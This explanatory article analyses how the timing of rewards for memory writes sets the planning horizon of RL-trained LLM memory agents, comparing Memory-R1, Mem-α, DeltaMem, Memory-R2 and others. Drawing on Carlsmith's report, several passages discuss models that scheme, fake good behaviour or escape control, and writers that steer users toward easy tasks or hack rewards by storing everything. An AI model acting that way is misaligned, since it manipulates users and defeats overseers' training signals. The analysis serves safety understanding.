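# How the span between a memory write and its reward sets the writer's planning horizon

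## How a memory write earns reward, and what a planning horizon is

Some AI systems write notes for themselves to read in later conversations. For example, a coding assistant might record that a project indents with tabs, then weeks later, in a conversation that starts without any earlier context, read the note and use tabs. A model can do this just by following instructions. More recently, developers have also trained models to write better notes by rewarding notes that turn out to help. A note may not help until many conversations later, so the developers have to decide how long to wait and how much late help should count. Those decisions determine how far ahead training pushes the model to plan.

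### Sessions, memory stores and memory writes

A session is one bounded stretch of work or conversation. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the documentation for a memory feature of its hosted agents, describes sessions that each start with a fresh context, meaning that the model has no text from earlier sessions in view. When a session ends, the agent loses whatever state it built up, except for what is in the memory store, a collection of text documents that appears inside the session as an ordinary folder. The agent reads and edits these documents with the same tools it uses on any other file, and a developer can attach one store to session after session. Other systems keep the store as database entries or as a graph of linked facts. The format hardly matters here, as long as the store is the only thing that survives the session.

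A memory write is an action that adds, changes or deletes an entry in the store. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) lists four memory actions (add, update, delete, retrieve), and the first three are writes. Deletion counts as a write because later sessions can no longer retrieve the entry. The writer is the model that makes the writes, and training adjusts its parameters according to the reward they earn.

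### How reward changes what the writer writes

In reinforcement learning, a model, called a policy, assigns a probability to each possible action. After it acts, it receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that actions followed by higher reward become more probable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* that, unlike with prompting or training on worked examples, the outcome of a later task can change an earlier decision about what to store.

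In *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe a Tencent system that cuts long interaction histories into chunks of about ten turns, a turn being one request and its response, and groups up to five consecutive chunks into a window. The same writer makes eight attempts at each window, each starting from an identical copy of the memory store and writing to it throughout the window. Each resulting store is then tested with questions. For each question, the memory system retrieves records from the store, a second model answers using only those records, and a third model grades the answer. Fei and colleagues keep the second and third models frozen, so a better score has to come from better memory writes.

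The algorithm then compares the eight attempts chunk by chunk. It takes each attempt's score for a chunk, subtracts the average of the eight, and divides by their standard deviation. Training makes what the writer wrote at that chunk more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative. This is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which in its standard form gives a whole attempt one score.

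The writer therefore learns from a write only if the scores differ. If a note from the first session would help with a question asked long after the scoring, all eight attempts get the same score whether they wrote the note or not, and the push on that write is zero. *MemBuilder* (2026) makes this complaint about earlier systems that gave one reward at the end of dozens of sessions, and replaces that reward with synthetic questions after each session. Every session then provides a signal, but a less meaningful one, because a question asked straight away tests whether a fact is recoverable, which is easier to establish than whether the fact ever helped anyone.

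Memory writes can earn reward without exam questions. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), a model learned from the reward for the coding agent's own tasks to write, search and reuse files as memory. Its 4-billion-parameter version had the highest average success rate across four test environments, ahead of memory systems that involve no training. But the files last for only one episode, a single run at a task, so notes can't help in later sessions.

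### The weights on later sessions

Nearly every scheme for rewarding memory writes fits one formula. Let rₙ₊ₖ be the task reward of the session that comes k sessions after session n, meaning the score for that session's ordinary work. A write in session n then receives the credit

credit = w₁·rₙ₊₁ + w₂·rₙ₊₂ + w₃·rₙ₊₃ + … = Σₖ wₖ·rₙ₊ₖ

Let k be the span, in sessions, between the write and the reward. The weight wₖ sets how much a reward at that span counts. The planning horizon is how many sessions ahead these weights give the writer an incentive to raise reward. If every weight after w₁ is zero, the horizon is one session, however long the memory store lasts.

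Suppose the writer has room for one note. Note A, which might record the status of a half-finished job, is worth 3 in the next session and nothing after that. Note B, which could record a user's formatting preference, is worth 1 in each of the next six sessions, so its total value is twice that of A. Whether training teaches the writer to prefer B depends on the weight given to each session's reward, and designers have four common ways of setting these weights.

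An **evaluation window** counts only the results from a fixed stretch of later sessions. With a window of one session, A earns 3 and B earns 1, so training favours A. The notes tie at three sessions and B leads from the fourth, so with a window of six sessions B leads 6 to 3.

GRPO uses these scores to update the writer. Suppose four of the eight attempts wrote A and four wrote B. Under the one-session window, the average score is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so A gets +1 and B gets −1. Under the six-session window, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so A gets −1 and B gets +1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, in this noise-free case a note that scores slightly higher than the alternative is reinforced as strongly as one that scores much higher.

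The window for counting results can move with each note or end at a fixed session, and with a fixed end the better choice of note depends on when it is written. Suppose the trainer counts results only up to session 7. A note from session 1 has six sessions in which to earn reward, but a note from session 5 has only two, and over two sessions A earns 3 and B earns 2. A writer with information about how much time remains should therefore write notes like B early on and notes like A towards the end. A writer without that information has to choose one kind of note for all six sessions in which a note can still earn reward, and B is then slightly better on average (3.5 against 3). *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) reports the same pattern in a simulated hopping robot. When the robot's controller had information about the time limit, it learned to throw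 itself forward in the last moments and fall over, since distance was rewarded and the fall carried no penalty.

**A cross-session discount** multiplies the reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each further session of delay, so the weights are 1, γ, γ², γ³ and so on. Note A still earns 3. Note B earns 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵, which is 2.94 at γ = 0.70 and 3.01 at γ = 0.71, so the preference switches from A to B just below 0.71. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, explains that a discount of γ amounts to assuming that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. At the switching point, that is a 29% chance per session, or an expected life of about three and a half sessions. Preferring A makes sense for a writer whose notes will probably stop being read within a few sessions, but a discount below 0.71 trains every writer as if its notes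 would be read for only that long.

Murphy calls an agent with a discount of zero completely "myopic" because it pursues only its immediate reward. In a memory system, however, the writer can have a longer horizon even when the reward formula's discount is zero. Fei and colleagues set theirs to zero, but it applies only to the score for recalling each chunk's facts. A second part of the reward, with double the weight, comes from questions that draw on several chunks, and the grader credits each chunk whose facts the answer recovered. A write in the first chunk can therefore earn reward from a question that also depends on the fifth. Since a chunk never crosses a session boundary, a window touches at most five sessions, so the credit can reach up to four sessions ahead.

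**Truncation of credit** gives a write no credit for effects beyond a fixed cut-off. In the formula it looks the same as a window, since both set the later weights to zero. But under truncation the later results may exist, and the algorithm does not carry them back to the write. When Fei and colleagues finish a window, they keep the best of the eight stores and start the next window from it. A bad note from the first window can keep causing wrong answers in the second and third, but training never penalises the write that produced it for those later errors. Fei and colleagues list this among the system's limitations.

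*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) treats the missing tail of rewards as a bias and gives a formula for how long to wait before it becomes negligible. If no session's reward exceeds 1, keeping the error below 0.1 takes about 44 sessions at a discount of 0.9 and about 11 at 0.71. These are worst-case figures, and ranking two notes correctly usually takes fewer sessions. But truncation and discounting together can reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. With a discount of 0.8 and no cut-off, B wins by 3.69 to 3. With a cut-off after four sessions and no discount, B wins by 4 to 3. With both, A wins by 3 to 2.95.

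**Bootstrapping** replaces rewards not yet seen with a learned estimate of future value. For example, the trainer might wait one session, take that session's reward, and add the model's estimate of the store's value from then on. For note A, that gives 3 + 0 = 3. For note B, with an accurate estimate and no discounting, it gives 1 + 5 = 6, the same total as a six-session window, but the trainer waits only one session. Pardo and colleagues trained the hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps, adding an estimated value at each cut-off, and it learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

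But the algorithm first has to learn the estimate. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm of this kind, value spreads backwards gradually. In Murphy's worked example, a reward of 1 at the end of a row of squares raises the estimate for the last square in the first episode, for the one before it in the second (to 0.9), and for the one before that in the third (to 0.81). If the estimate for a store containing B also starts at zero, training favours A until that estimate passes 2. Estimates can also go badly wrong, because the algorithm learns partly from its own estimates. Murphy describes conditions under which they grow without limit.

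| How the trainer sets the weights | Credit for A | Credit for B | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-session window | 3 | 1 | A |
| Three-session window | 3 | 3 | neither |
| Six-session window | 3 | 6 | B |
| Six-session window, discount 0.5 | 3 | 1.97 | A |
| Six-session window, discount 0.8 | 3 | 3.69 | B |
| Cut-off after four sessions, discount 0.8 | 3 | 2.95 | A |
| One-session window plus an accurate estimate of later value | 3 | 6 | B |

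Although B is the better note, designers use the short settings mostly because of noise. The reward six sessions from now depends on what the user asks and on everything the model does in between, so it is weak evidence about one note written today. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) explain in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* that discounting makes the training signal less erratic because it effectively leaves fewer reward terms in the calculation. A designer may therefore pick a low discount factor without having a view about how far ahead the writer should plan.

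### Three lengths that are easy to confuse

The retention span is how long a fact must stay in the store for the writer to pass a test on it. If a test in session 40 requires a birthday that the user mentioned in session 1, the retention span is 39 sessions. A writer can pass this test without having learned to plan 39 sessions ahead. A trainer could reward the writer immediately for recording birthdays accurately, and the entry would then stay in the store until session 40 because nothing deleted it.

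Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separated memory from foresight with two mazes. In the first, the agent sees at the start which of two goals is the right one, walks down a long corridor, and must turn the correct way at the end. Every wrong step brings an immediate penalty, so the task demands a long memory and almost no foresight. In the second maze, the information is one step behind the starting point. The agent must first step back to see it, and that step earns a reward only at the far end of the corridor. Agents built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, solved the first maze even when it required remembering 1,500 steps back, but failed the second once the corridor reached 250 steps.

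The same study defines the length of a credit assignment problem as the number of future steps needed for the best action to earn more reward than the alternatives. Here the choice between A and B has a length of four sessions, because B first overtakes A in the fourth. A writer with a planning horizon of three sessions or fewer cannot learn to choose B, no matter how reliably the store keeps it.

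Many memory systems train on conversations recorded or generated in advance, as Fei and colleagues do. Their writer can change what the store contains, and so how well the second model answers, but it cannot change what the user says next. Even if reward reaches back across several sessions, the writer can earn it only by preserving facts. In live use, a note can alter what happens in the next session, so the same weights reward a much wider range of behaviour.

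The learned horizon is how far ahead the trained model actually aims, and it can be shorter or longer than the planning horizon. It was shorter in the second maze, where the agents failed to act on the final reward even though it lay inside the training episode. Carlsmith (2023) imagines a case where it is longer in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn the goal of maximising gold coins over all time. That goal may earn as much reward in training as the ten-minute version, in which case the reward would not correct it.

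### The episode on paper and the episode in effect

Carlsmith also makes the most important distinction for this subject, between two senses of "episode," the unit into which researchers usually divide training. The "intuitive episode" is the unit the designer has in mind, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user, with a reward at the end. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actually pressures the model to optimize, meaning the time after an action during which its consequences can still influence updates to the model. This period can't extend past the end of training. If training runs from January to July, no update can depend on what an action leads to in August.

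Designers tend to assume that the intuitive and incentivized episodes coincide, and Carlsmith gives some reasons why this is easy to assume: the reward arrives at the end of the unit, the environment resets between units, or actions in one unit have no obvious way of affecting the next. A memory store undermines the last two reasons, because it persists when the context resets and its notes are meant to affect the next session. A developer who says that a writer trains "on single sessions" is therefore describing the intuitive episode. The planning horizon is the incentivized episode, counted in sessions, and finding it requires checking which later rewards reach which writes. The formula above is the place to start, but it can understate the horizon, for instance when the next session's reward includes credit for that session's notes, or when some process above ordinary training selects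 among whole learners.

Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode doesn't count a grader's predictions about later sessions. Suppose a grader reads each note as soon as the writer produces it, predicts how useful it will be over the next fifty sessions, and rewards it accordingly. Those sessions haven't happened yet, so their results can't have influenced the update. But Carlsmith warns that such predictions are one way to train a model with a long horizon using short episodes. If the grader were good enough, the writer would learn to prefer B from a reward given the same day it wrote the note.

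If the horizon is too short, the writer neglects notes like B, and users have to repeat their preferences every week. A horizon that is too long gives the writer a reason to shape later sessions. A note that steers the user towards easy tasks can raise the reward of session n + 5 just as an honest reminder can, and training can reinforce either one. Carlsmith worries about scheming by models whose goals extend past the incentivized episode, and his report suggests training on shorter-horizon tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce that risk. It adds that a model whose only goal is reward within the episode may still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape human control, to get that reward, especially if the episode is quite long.

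## Scoring notes within one stream of conversation: Memory-R1, Mem-α and DeltaMem

The easiest way to train a memory writer is on recorded conversations, because nobody has to wait weeks for a real user to come back. The writer takes notes as it reads the text, and the trainer scores the resulting memory store. The trainer still has to choose when to score it, and researchers have tried doing so after a single change, after the whole stream of text, and at the end of one session.

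### When the score arrives

Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a writer that makes one change at a time. It receives a new piece of information from a conversation, along with related entries from the store, and chooses one of four operations: add an entry, update one, delete one, or change nothing. A second model, the answer agent, then uses the store to answer a question, and the reward depends only on that answer:

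reward = 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise

The answer agent stays frozen while the writer trains. In the GRPO version, the algorithm compares several candidate operations on the same store.

In one of the paper's examples, Andrew adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. The untrained writer treated the second adoption as a contradiction, so it deleted Buddy and added Scout. After training, it made one update that recorded both dogs. A question about how many dogs Andrew has can distinguish these two operations without any further conversation.

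Yan and colleagues give two accounts of when the question comes during training. In the first, another model builds a store from the preceding turns, the writer handles the current turn, and a question linked to that turn follows at once. The planning horizon is then zero sessions, because no later session affects the reward. In the second, the writer starts with an empty store and works through every turn of a dialogue before the answer agent gets any questions. The dialogues come from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations with questions about them, and each can run to 35 sessions. If the writer reads a whole conversation of that length, the reward for a write in the first session comes 34 sessions later. The paper presents both accounts as the training procedure, so a reader would have to check the code to find the system's horizon.

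Wang, Takanobu and colleagues (2025), in *Mem-α*, clearly put the score at the end. Their writer reads a sequence of n chunks of text, and at each chunk it can insert, update or delete several entries. After the last chunk, a fixed search method retrieves entries from the final store and a frozen model uses them to answer questions. The writes at chunk t then earn

rewardₜ = Q + Fₜ + 0.05·C + 0.1·Vₜ

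Here Q is the score on the questions, and C rewards a compact store (it is 1 minus the length of the store divided by the length of the text). Fₜ is the share of the writer's memory commands at chunk t that ran without error, and Vₜ is the share that a separate model judged to be sensible. (One passage of the paper gives the last weight as 1, but the main results match 0.1.)

Q and C depend on the final store, so every chunk gets the same value for them. This part of the reward comes n − t chunks after a write at chunk t, with no discount for the delay. Fₜ and Vₜ depend only on what the writer did at chunk t, so the formula adds an immediate reward to a long-horizon one.

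Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaMem*, drop the questions altogether. They argue that the answering model makes too many mistakes of its own to give a reliable signal, and that a set of questions can't always cover every entry in the store. Instead, they score the writer right after a session by comparing its store with a target store, which contains what a perfect writer would have left. The reward is

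reward = 0.1·format + 0.1·retrieval + 0.8·match

The first two parts check that the writer followed the required format and found the existing entries it needed. To calculate the match, the algorithm sets aside the entries that the two stores have in common and pairs up the rest by similarity of meaning, ignoring any pair with a similarity below 0.75. Each pair then gets a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of the target entry's keywords that appear in the writer's entry. Let S be the sum of these scores. Then

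precision = S / (number of unshared entries in the writer's store)

recall = S / (number of unshared entries in the target store)

match = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the writer's store has five unshared entries and the target has four. The algorithm finds three pairs, which score 1, 1 and 0.5, so S is 2.5. Precision is 0.5, recall is 0.625 and the match is 0.56. With full marks for format and retrieval, the reward is 0.64. Padding the store with extra entries lowers precision, and leaving facts out lowers recall.

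Here, the reward comes in the same session as the write. Each training example also starts from the correct memory store for that point in the conversation, not the one the writer built earlier. A mistake in session 3 therefore can't carry over to session 4 during training, although it would in use.

### What the training achieved

Yan and colleagues needed only 152 training questions, all from LoCoMo. On 1,307 other LoCoMo questions, their best 8-billion-parameter system had an F1 score (here, word overlap between an answer and the reference) of 45.02 out of 100, against 30.41 for Mem0, an existing memory system that relies on prompting. Only part of this gap can be credited to rewarding memory writes, because the winning system's answer agent was also trained separately. A version of the system that learned by imitating GPT-5, with no reward, reached 42.81, and reinforcement learning added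 about 2 points to that.

The *Mem-α* writer has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 562 examples, including conversations, documents and books. It averaged 0.642 on validation tasks similar to its training data. The same model scored 0.389 before training, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the text directly, up to its limit of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), scored 0.588. No training example was longer than 30,000 tokens, but the writer also worked on texts of more than 400,000. The retention span in use can therefore be far longer than any in training, without a longer planning horizon.

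In an ablation, Wang and colleagues removed the immediate part of the reward by setting the weight on Vₜ to zero, and the average fell from 0.642 to 0.543. That is still well above the untrained model's 0.389, so the question score at the end of the stream accounts for much of the improvement, but not all of it.

For DeltaMem, a language model generated 300 fictional users with 25 life events each, which gave 7,500 dialogues. Nine-tenths went into training and the rest into validation. The trained 8-billion-parameter version scored 75.13 on LoCoMo, this time with a language model as the judge. LightMem, the best training-free system that Zhang and colleagues compared it with, scored 66.43. DeltaMem scored 71.04 before any training, so about half of the trained version's lead over LightMem comes from the system's design.

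A second benchmark, HaluMem, scores extracting facts separately from answering questions with them. Training raised DeltaMem's extraction score from 68.02 to 80.65, but its question-answering score only from 62.50 to 66.43. This is roughly what one would expect from a reward for matching a reference store. Many of the extra facts the writer learned to record were probably not needed to answer any question.

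Zhang and colleagues also list Memory-R1 at 62.34 on LoCoMo, even though its training used LoCoMo and DeltaMem's did not. The two systems have different base models and designs, so this comparison can't establish whether scoring after one session works better than scoring after a long dialogue.

### Which of the two notes each reward favours

In the earlier example, note A is worth 3 in the next session and nothing after that, while note B is worth 1 in each of the next six sessions. Two of these systems score answers to questions, so each point of value here stands for one question that would come up in a later session and could be answered from the note.

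Memory-R1's first procedure assigns the score before any later session, so the values 3 and 6 do not affect it. Training favours A if the question attached to the current turn is about the half-finished job, and B if it is about the user's formatting preference.

In Mem-α, which note wins depends on how often the final exam asks about each fact. Suppose the stream continues for six more sessions and the exam contains every question that those sessions raised. Note A answers three of them and note B answers six, so training favours B, just as a six-session evaluation window would. But exams seldom repeat a question six times. If the exam asks once about the formatting preference and once about each of three job details, A wins by 3 to 1. The wait between write and score is the same in both cases, so a long wait trains the writer to favour lasting notes only if the exam reflects how often later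 sessions would need each fact. The same condition applies to Memory-R1's second procedure, which asks one question per dialogue, so that over many updates the note that answers more of the questions wins.

The two notes score the same under DeltaMem's reward. DeltaMem's data generator records many facts for each session, so the target store would probably contain both notes. If those are the only two entries in the target and the writer has room for one, either choice gives a precision of 1, recall of 0.5 and match of 0.67.

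| Reward | Wait between write and score | Note favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1, first procedure | One operation | Whichever the attached question is about |
| Memory-R1, second procedure | The rest of the dialogue | Whichever answers more questions |
| Mem-α, exam repeats recurring questions | The rest of the stream | B, by 6 to 3 |
| Mem-α, exam asks each question once | The rest of the stream | A, by 3 to 1 |
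| DeltaMem | The rest of the session | Neither |

A target store could in principle favour B if its builder left out facts that will soon be useless. The writer would then learn to prefer lasting notes through a grader's predictions, which is the route Carlsmith warns about. DeltaMem's generator has the user's whole series of events when it picks a memory for later events to revise, but it uses that knowledge to decide how the memory should change, not to leave out such facts.

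### What fixed questions leave out

All three writers train on text that doesn't depend on what they write. In LoCoMo, the conversation is between two other speakers. Mem-α's chunks all exist before the writer sees the first one. DeltaMem's generator chooses the correct memory operations first, then writes a dialogue to fit them.

As with the recorded conversations that train Hy-Memory, the writer can therefore earn reward only by preserving facts. A note recommending easy tasks to the user would earn nothing, because no user would receive the recommendation, and it might lower the writer's reward by cluttering the store. The writer has no more reason to steer the user when the reward arrives 34 sessions later than when it arrives immediately.

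These benchmarks therefore measure retention, but not whether a writer with a longer horizon would start to influence its users, because neither the training nor the tests let it do so.

The writer can influence only its own later writes. In Mem-α and in Memory-R1's second procedure, the writer has access to its earlier entries when it makes new ones. It might start an entry for a project in an early chunk so that later facts about the project are easier to file, and the final score would reward that. These writers can therefore learn a little planning, but only about how to lay out the store. Memory-R1's first procedure and DeltaMem don't reward even this, because each training example begins with a store that the writer didn't build and ends before it writes again.

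A writer can still game its reward in other ways when the questions are fixed. The most obvious way is to store everything, so Wang and colleagues reward compact stores. To prevent reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended job), Zhang and colleagues give no credit for matches that come from updates the target didn't call for. Storing everything and making uncalled-for updates both make the store worse, but neither depends on what happens in a later session.

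### Credit from later work

A writer can also learn from the results of its own later tasks, as in CAMG-RL, the training method in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*. Its memory files last only one episode, and the paper leaves memory across episodes to future work. But in Shop, one of its four environments, each episode contains six shopping sessions. After each correct purchase, the environment clears the transcript and the browser but keeps the files. A later request may depend on a detail, such as a colour, from something the customer said or bought earlier.

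CAMG-RL applies no discount within an episode, so the outcome of the sixth purchase counts in full towards the reward for a note written in the first session. With rewards like those in the two-note example, a note written in session 1 can collect reward over five later sessions, and B would score 5 to A's 3. After session 4 only two sessions remain, so A would score higher, by 3 to 2.

There is good evidence that this delayed reward trains the memory writes. In one experiment, the researchers kept the rewards the same but stopped the algorithm from directly updating the model on any response that touched a memory file. Average success across the four environments fell from 54.4% to 21.1%, close to the untrained model's 17.4%. The strongest competing method, which trains the model to summarise its own context, averaged 48.0%. In Shop, however, that method did just as well (97.5% against 97.1%),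 so the overall lead comes from the other three environments, where an episode is one long task.

Shop also fixes its requests in advance, so the model can't talk the customer into an easier purchase. The model still affects what comes next, because a wrong purchase ends the episode. A useful note can therefore earn reward both by helping with the purchase it is about and by keeping the episode going.

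When one score covers many writes, the trainer also has to decide how to share it out. Fei and colleagues compare earlier methods partly on how they do this. MemAgent, which keeps a short running summary of a long document, gives every step the same final score. Mem-α shares its question score among all writes but adds checks on each one. Fei and colleagues object that a shared score rewards unused notes and penalises good notes made in the same attempt as a bad one. Their own system, Hy-Memory, avoids this by tracing credit to individual chunks.

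They object to Memory-R1 for a different reason, which is that its results mix the effects of a better writer and a better reader, because the answer agent learns too. That is a fair criticism of the score of 45.02 on LoCoMo, but it doesn't apply to the writer's reward, since the answer agent is frozen while the writer trains.

Hy-Memory averaged 55.49% across four memory frameworks, compared with 54.62% for Claude Opus 5 in the same role and 47.66% for Hy-Memory's own base model. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from tracing credit, because the writer first learned from a larger model, and Fei and colleagues ran no experiment comparing traced credit with shared credit.

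Huang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as a way to optimise memory decisions for their long-term effects, but the period over which reward shapes memory has not grown steadily from one paper to the next. Memory-R1 appeared in August 2025, with a wait of either one operation or a whole dialogue between write and reward. Mem-α followed a month later and scored the whole stream. DeltaMem cut the period back to one session in April 2026. In May, Memory-R2 scored memory after as many as 32 sessions, but in October Hy-Memory limited credit to windows of at most five sessions. DeltaMem and Hy-Memory, like MemBuilder, were designed to give more frequent feedback than a single score at the end of a long stream.

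## Scoring memory after 8, 16 and 32 sessions: Memory-R2

In a 32-session conversation, a note written in session 3 has to last through 29 more sessions, and the writer can overwrite or delete it in any of them. *Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for this that scores notes both at the end of the session that produced them and at the end of the whole conversation, so the same write can earn rewards at two very different spans.

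### Past writes as part of the future environment

GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. In a long conversation, every attempt starts with an empty memory store, but the stores soon differ. Suppose one attempt records a speaker's job in session 1 and another doesn't. In session 20 the speaker gets promoted. The attempt with the note only has to update it, while the other has to work out from a passing remark what the job was. If the attempt with the note scores higher, the note from session 1 may be the reason, but GRPO also reinforces whatever that attempt did in session 20.

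Yan and colleagues describe this as memory making a model's past actions part of its future environment. When an answer is wrong, the model may have handled the fact badly in the current session, started the session with an already damaged entry, or overwritten a good entry in a later update. A single score for the whole attempt doesn't show which of these happened.

Memory-R2 calls the resulting training signal noisy or biased. The evidence for noise is stronger. *Learning What to Remember* (Tang, Liu and Sarabi, 2026) proves for a related algorithm that the value already in the store before a write has no effect on the average update for that write, because the writer can no longer change it. Subtracting that value reduced the variance of the updates by about 25% in one test (confidence interval 6% to 43%). The proof doesn't apply exactly to GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation.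 Even without bias, noise can ruin training if the algorithm averages over only a few attempts.

The "environment" here is only the memory store, because Yan and colleagues train on LoCoMo's fixed conversations.

### Two scores for each session

The system splits each session into chunks, and a 7-billion-parameter model processes each chunk in two roles, with a different prompt for each. The fact extractor lists the facts worth keeping, and the memory manager inserts, updates or deletes entries in the memory store. A larger, frozen model then answers questions from the store.

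Let Qₜ be the questions whose evidence lies in session t. The reward for a store M after s sessions is

R(M, Qₜ, s) = F1(M, Qₜ) − 0.3 · excess(M, s)

F1 is averaged over the questions in Qₜ. The excess is zero while the store is below a fixed fraction of the length of the first s sessions. Above that limit, the excess is the number of tokens over the limit divided by the length of those sessions.

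In the global branch, the writer works through the whole conversation of T sessions 16 times. Let M_T be the store at the end of an attempt. The attempt's score for session t is

global score = R(M_T, Qₜ, T)

For the local branch, the algorithm then picks about half of the sessions at random. For each one, it chooses one of the 16 attempts, restores the store that this attempt had just before the session, and runs the session again four times. Let Mₜ be the store at the end of such a rerun. Its score is

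local score = R(Mₜ, Qₜ, t)

In both branches, GRPO converts each score into an advantage, which is the score's distance from the group mean in standard deviations. The group is the 16 attempts in the global branch and the four reruns in the local branch. All the writer's actions in session t of an attempt get the same advantage. The local comparison is fairer than the global one because all four reruns start from the same store.

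Both branches use the same questions about session t, but at different times. The span of a write in session t is T − t sessions in the global branch and zero in the local branch. For session 3 of a 32-session conversation, the global span is 29 sessions. The algorithm averages the updates from both branches. With the published settings, a 32-session conversation yields 512 scored sessions from the global branch and about 64 from the local branch, so the long span dominates.

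### A fact stored in session 3 and deleted in session 20

Suppose a speaker mentions in session 3 that she is allergic to peanuts, and the writer stores this. In session 20 she says that she isn't allergic to cats after all, and the writer wrongly deletes the peanut entry. Five questions depend on session 3, one of them about the peanut allergy. The store stays within its size limit, and the answering model gets a question right whenever the store contains the relevant fact.

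| Score | Span | Entry survives | Writer deletes entry in session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 3, global | 29 sessions | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Session 3, local | 0 sessions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Session 20, global | 12 sessions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Session 20, local | 0 sessions | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The global score for session 3 falls, so the algorithm penalises that session's writes, although nothing was wrong with them. The local score for session 3 doesn't change, because the rerun ends 17 sessions before the deletion. Neither score for session 20 changes, because no question about session 20 involves peanuts. The published formulas therefore don't penalise the writer for the deletion itself. If the store had been over its size limit, the deletion would have raised both scores for session 20.

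The code may differ from the formulas. The released model's Hugging Face page, *Memory-R2 7B*, describes the reward as a "cumulative" F1 for each session. If this means the test after session 20 also covers facts from earlier sessions, the local branch would penalise the deletion immediately.

The size of the penalty for session 3 depends on the other attempts. If 4 of the 16 delete the entry, the average global score for session 3 is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.087. The writes in session 3 then get an advantage of −1.73 in those four attempts and +0.58 in the other twelve. If all 16 attempts wrote the same note, these updates cancel out, and the misplaced penalty does little harm. But if the four attempts wrote a vaguer note, such as "has an allergy", which is easier to confuse with the cat allergy, the penalty is deserved. The writer then learns to word its notes in session 3 so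 that it doesn't delete them in session 20.

Other systems assign some of the blame to the deletion. *Uni-Mem* (Xia, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracks the edit history of each entry. If the writer creates an entry at step 5, updates it at step 12 and deletes it at step 20, all three steps share the score for the questions that depend on it. This added only 0.27 percentage points to the system's accuracy on LoCoMo in one setting and 0.74 in another, so failing to blame the deletion probably reduces accuracy only slightly on this benchmark.

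Tang and colleagues compare the memory just before and just after each rewrite on the same tasks. Let F(m, j) be the score on task j with memory m, and let N be the last task. The gain from rewrite t is

gainₜ = Σⱼ₌ₜᴺ [F(mₜ, j) − F(mₜ₋₁, j)]

If the peanut question comes at the end of the conversation, storing the fact has a gain of +1 and deleting it has a gain of −1. Each rewrite's credit is its own gain plus the gains of all later rewrites, so session 3 gets 0 and session 20 gets −1. The sessions in between also get −1, but this noise averages out over many attempts.

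### How far ahead each branch pushes the writer

With only the local branch, the writer would have a planning horizon of zero sessions, so it would have no incentive to write notes that survive the next session. The global branch rewards notes that last until the end of the conversation, which is 31 sessions away for session 1.

To last, a note must stay easy to find. By the end of training on 32 sessions, the store held 483 entries. When Yan and colleagues trained their own answering model, they gave it at most 30 entries per speaker for each question, chosen by similarity. A vague note might pass the test after session 3, when there are few other entries, and fail after session 32 because other entries rank above it.

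The longer span doesn't teach the writer to prefer notes that are useful more often. As with Mem-α, that preference depends on how often each fact is needed to answer the questions, which are the same in both branches.

The writer also earns nothing in session 3 for making session 10 go better. Mem-α can reward an early entry that makes later facts easier to file, but Memory-R2 divides the questions by session, so session 10 gets the credit for any improvement there. Each session inherits its environment from earlier ones, but the reward for its writes depends almost entirely on what happens to its own facts. The size penalty is an exception, because in the global branch an oversized store lowers every session's score equally.

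Tang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the span of credit matters. Their writer reads scientific papers in chunks and keeps notes of at most 256 tokens, which a frozen model uses to extract information from each chunk. When they measured the effect of each rewrite only on the current chunk, the trained writer did not consistently beat having no memory. Only the version that also counted the effect on all later chunks did so, raising F1 from 40.0 to 51.3 for identifying entities and from 18.0 to 26.5 for the relations between them. These are chunks of one document, not sessions, but the choice between immediate and later credit is the same.

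### From 8 to 16 to 32 sessions

Yan and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data on conversations cut off after 8 sessions, then for five passes on conversations cut off after 16, and then for another five on the full 32 sessions. The longest possible span in the global branch therefore grew from 7 sessions to 15 and then to 31. At the end of each stage, they kept the checkpoint with the best validation score and began the next stage from it.

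For comparison, Memory-R2 also reports a run trained on 32 sessions from the start with the same amount of computation. Validation F1 peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, while the share of required evidence missing from the store rose from under 10% to over 70%. Each entry is labeled with the dialogue turn it came from, and evidence counts as missing if no entry refers to its turn. The store grew at first and then shrank erratically. With the curriculum, F1 held steady near 0.50, less than 7% of the evidence was missing, and the store grew smoothly from 194 entries at the end of the first stage to 416 and then 483.

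Yan and colleagues then tested variants of the method on seven other LoCoMo conversations:

| Variant | F1 | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.67 | 6.7% |
| Without local reruns | 46.62 | 10.2% |
| Only the memory manager trained | 45.34 | 16.1% |
| Separate parameters for the two roles | 44.31 | 33.0% |
| Longer outputs count for more in training | 43.53 | 8.3% |
| One role does both jobs | 39.14 | 18.0% |
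| Only the fact extractor trained | 28.30 | 56.5% |
| Without the curriculum | 24.12 | 46.5% |

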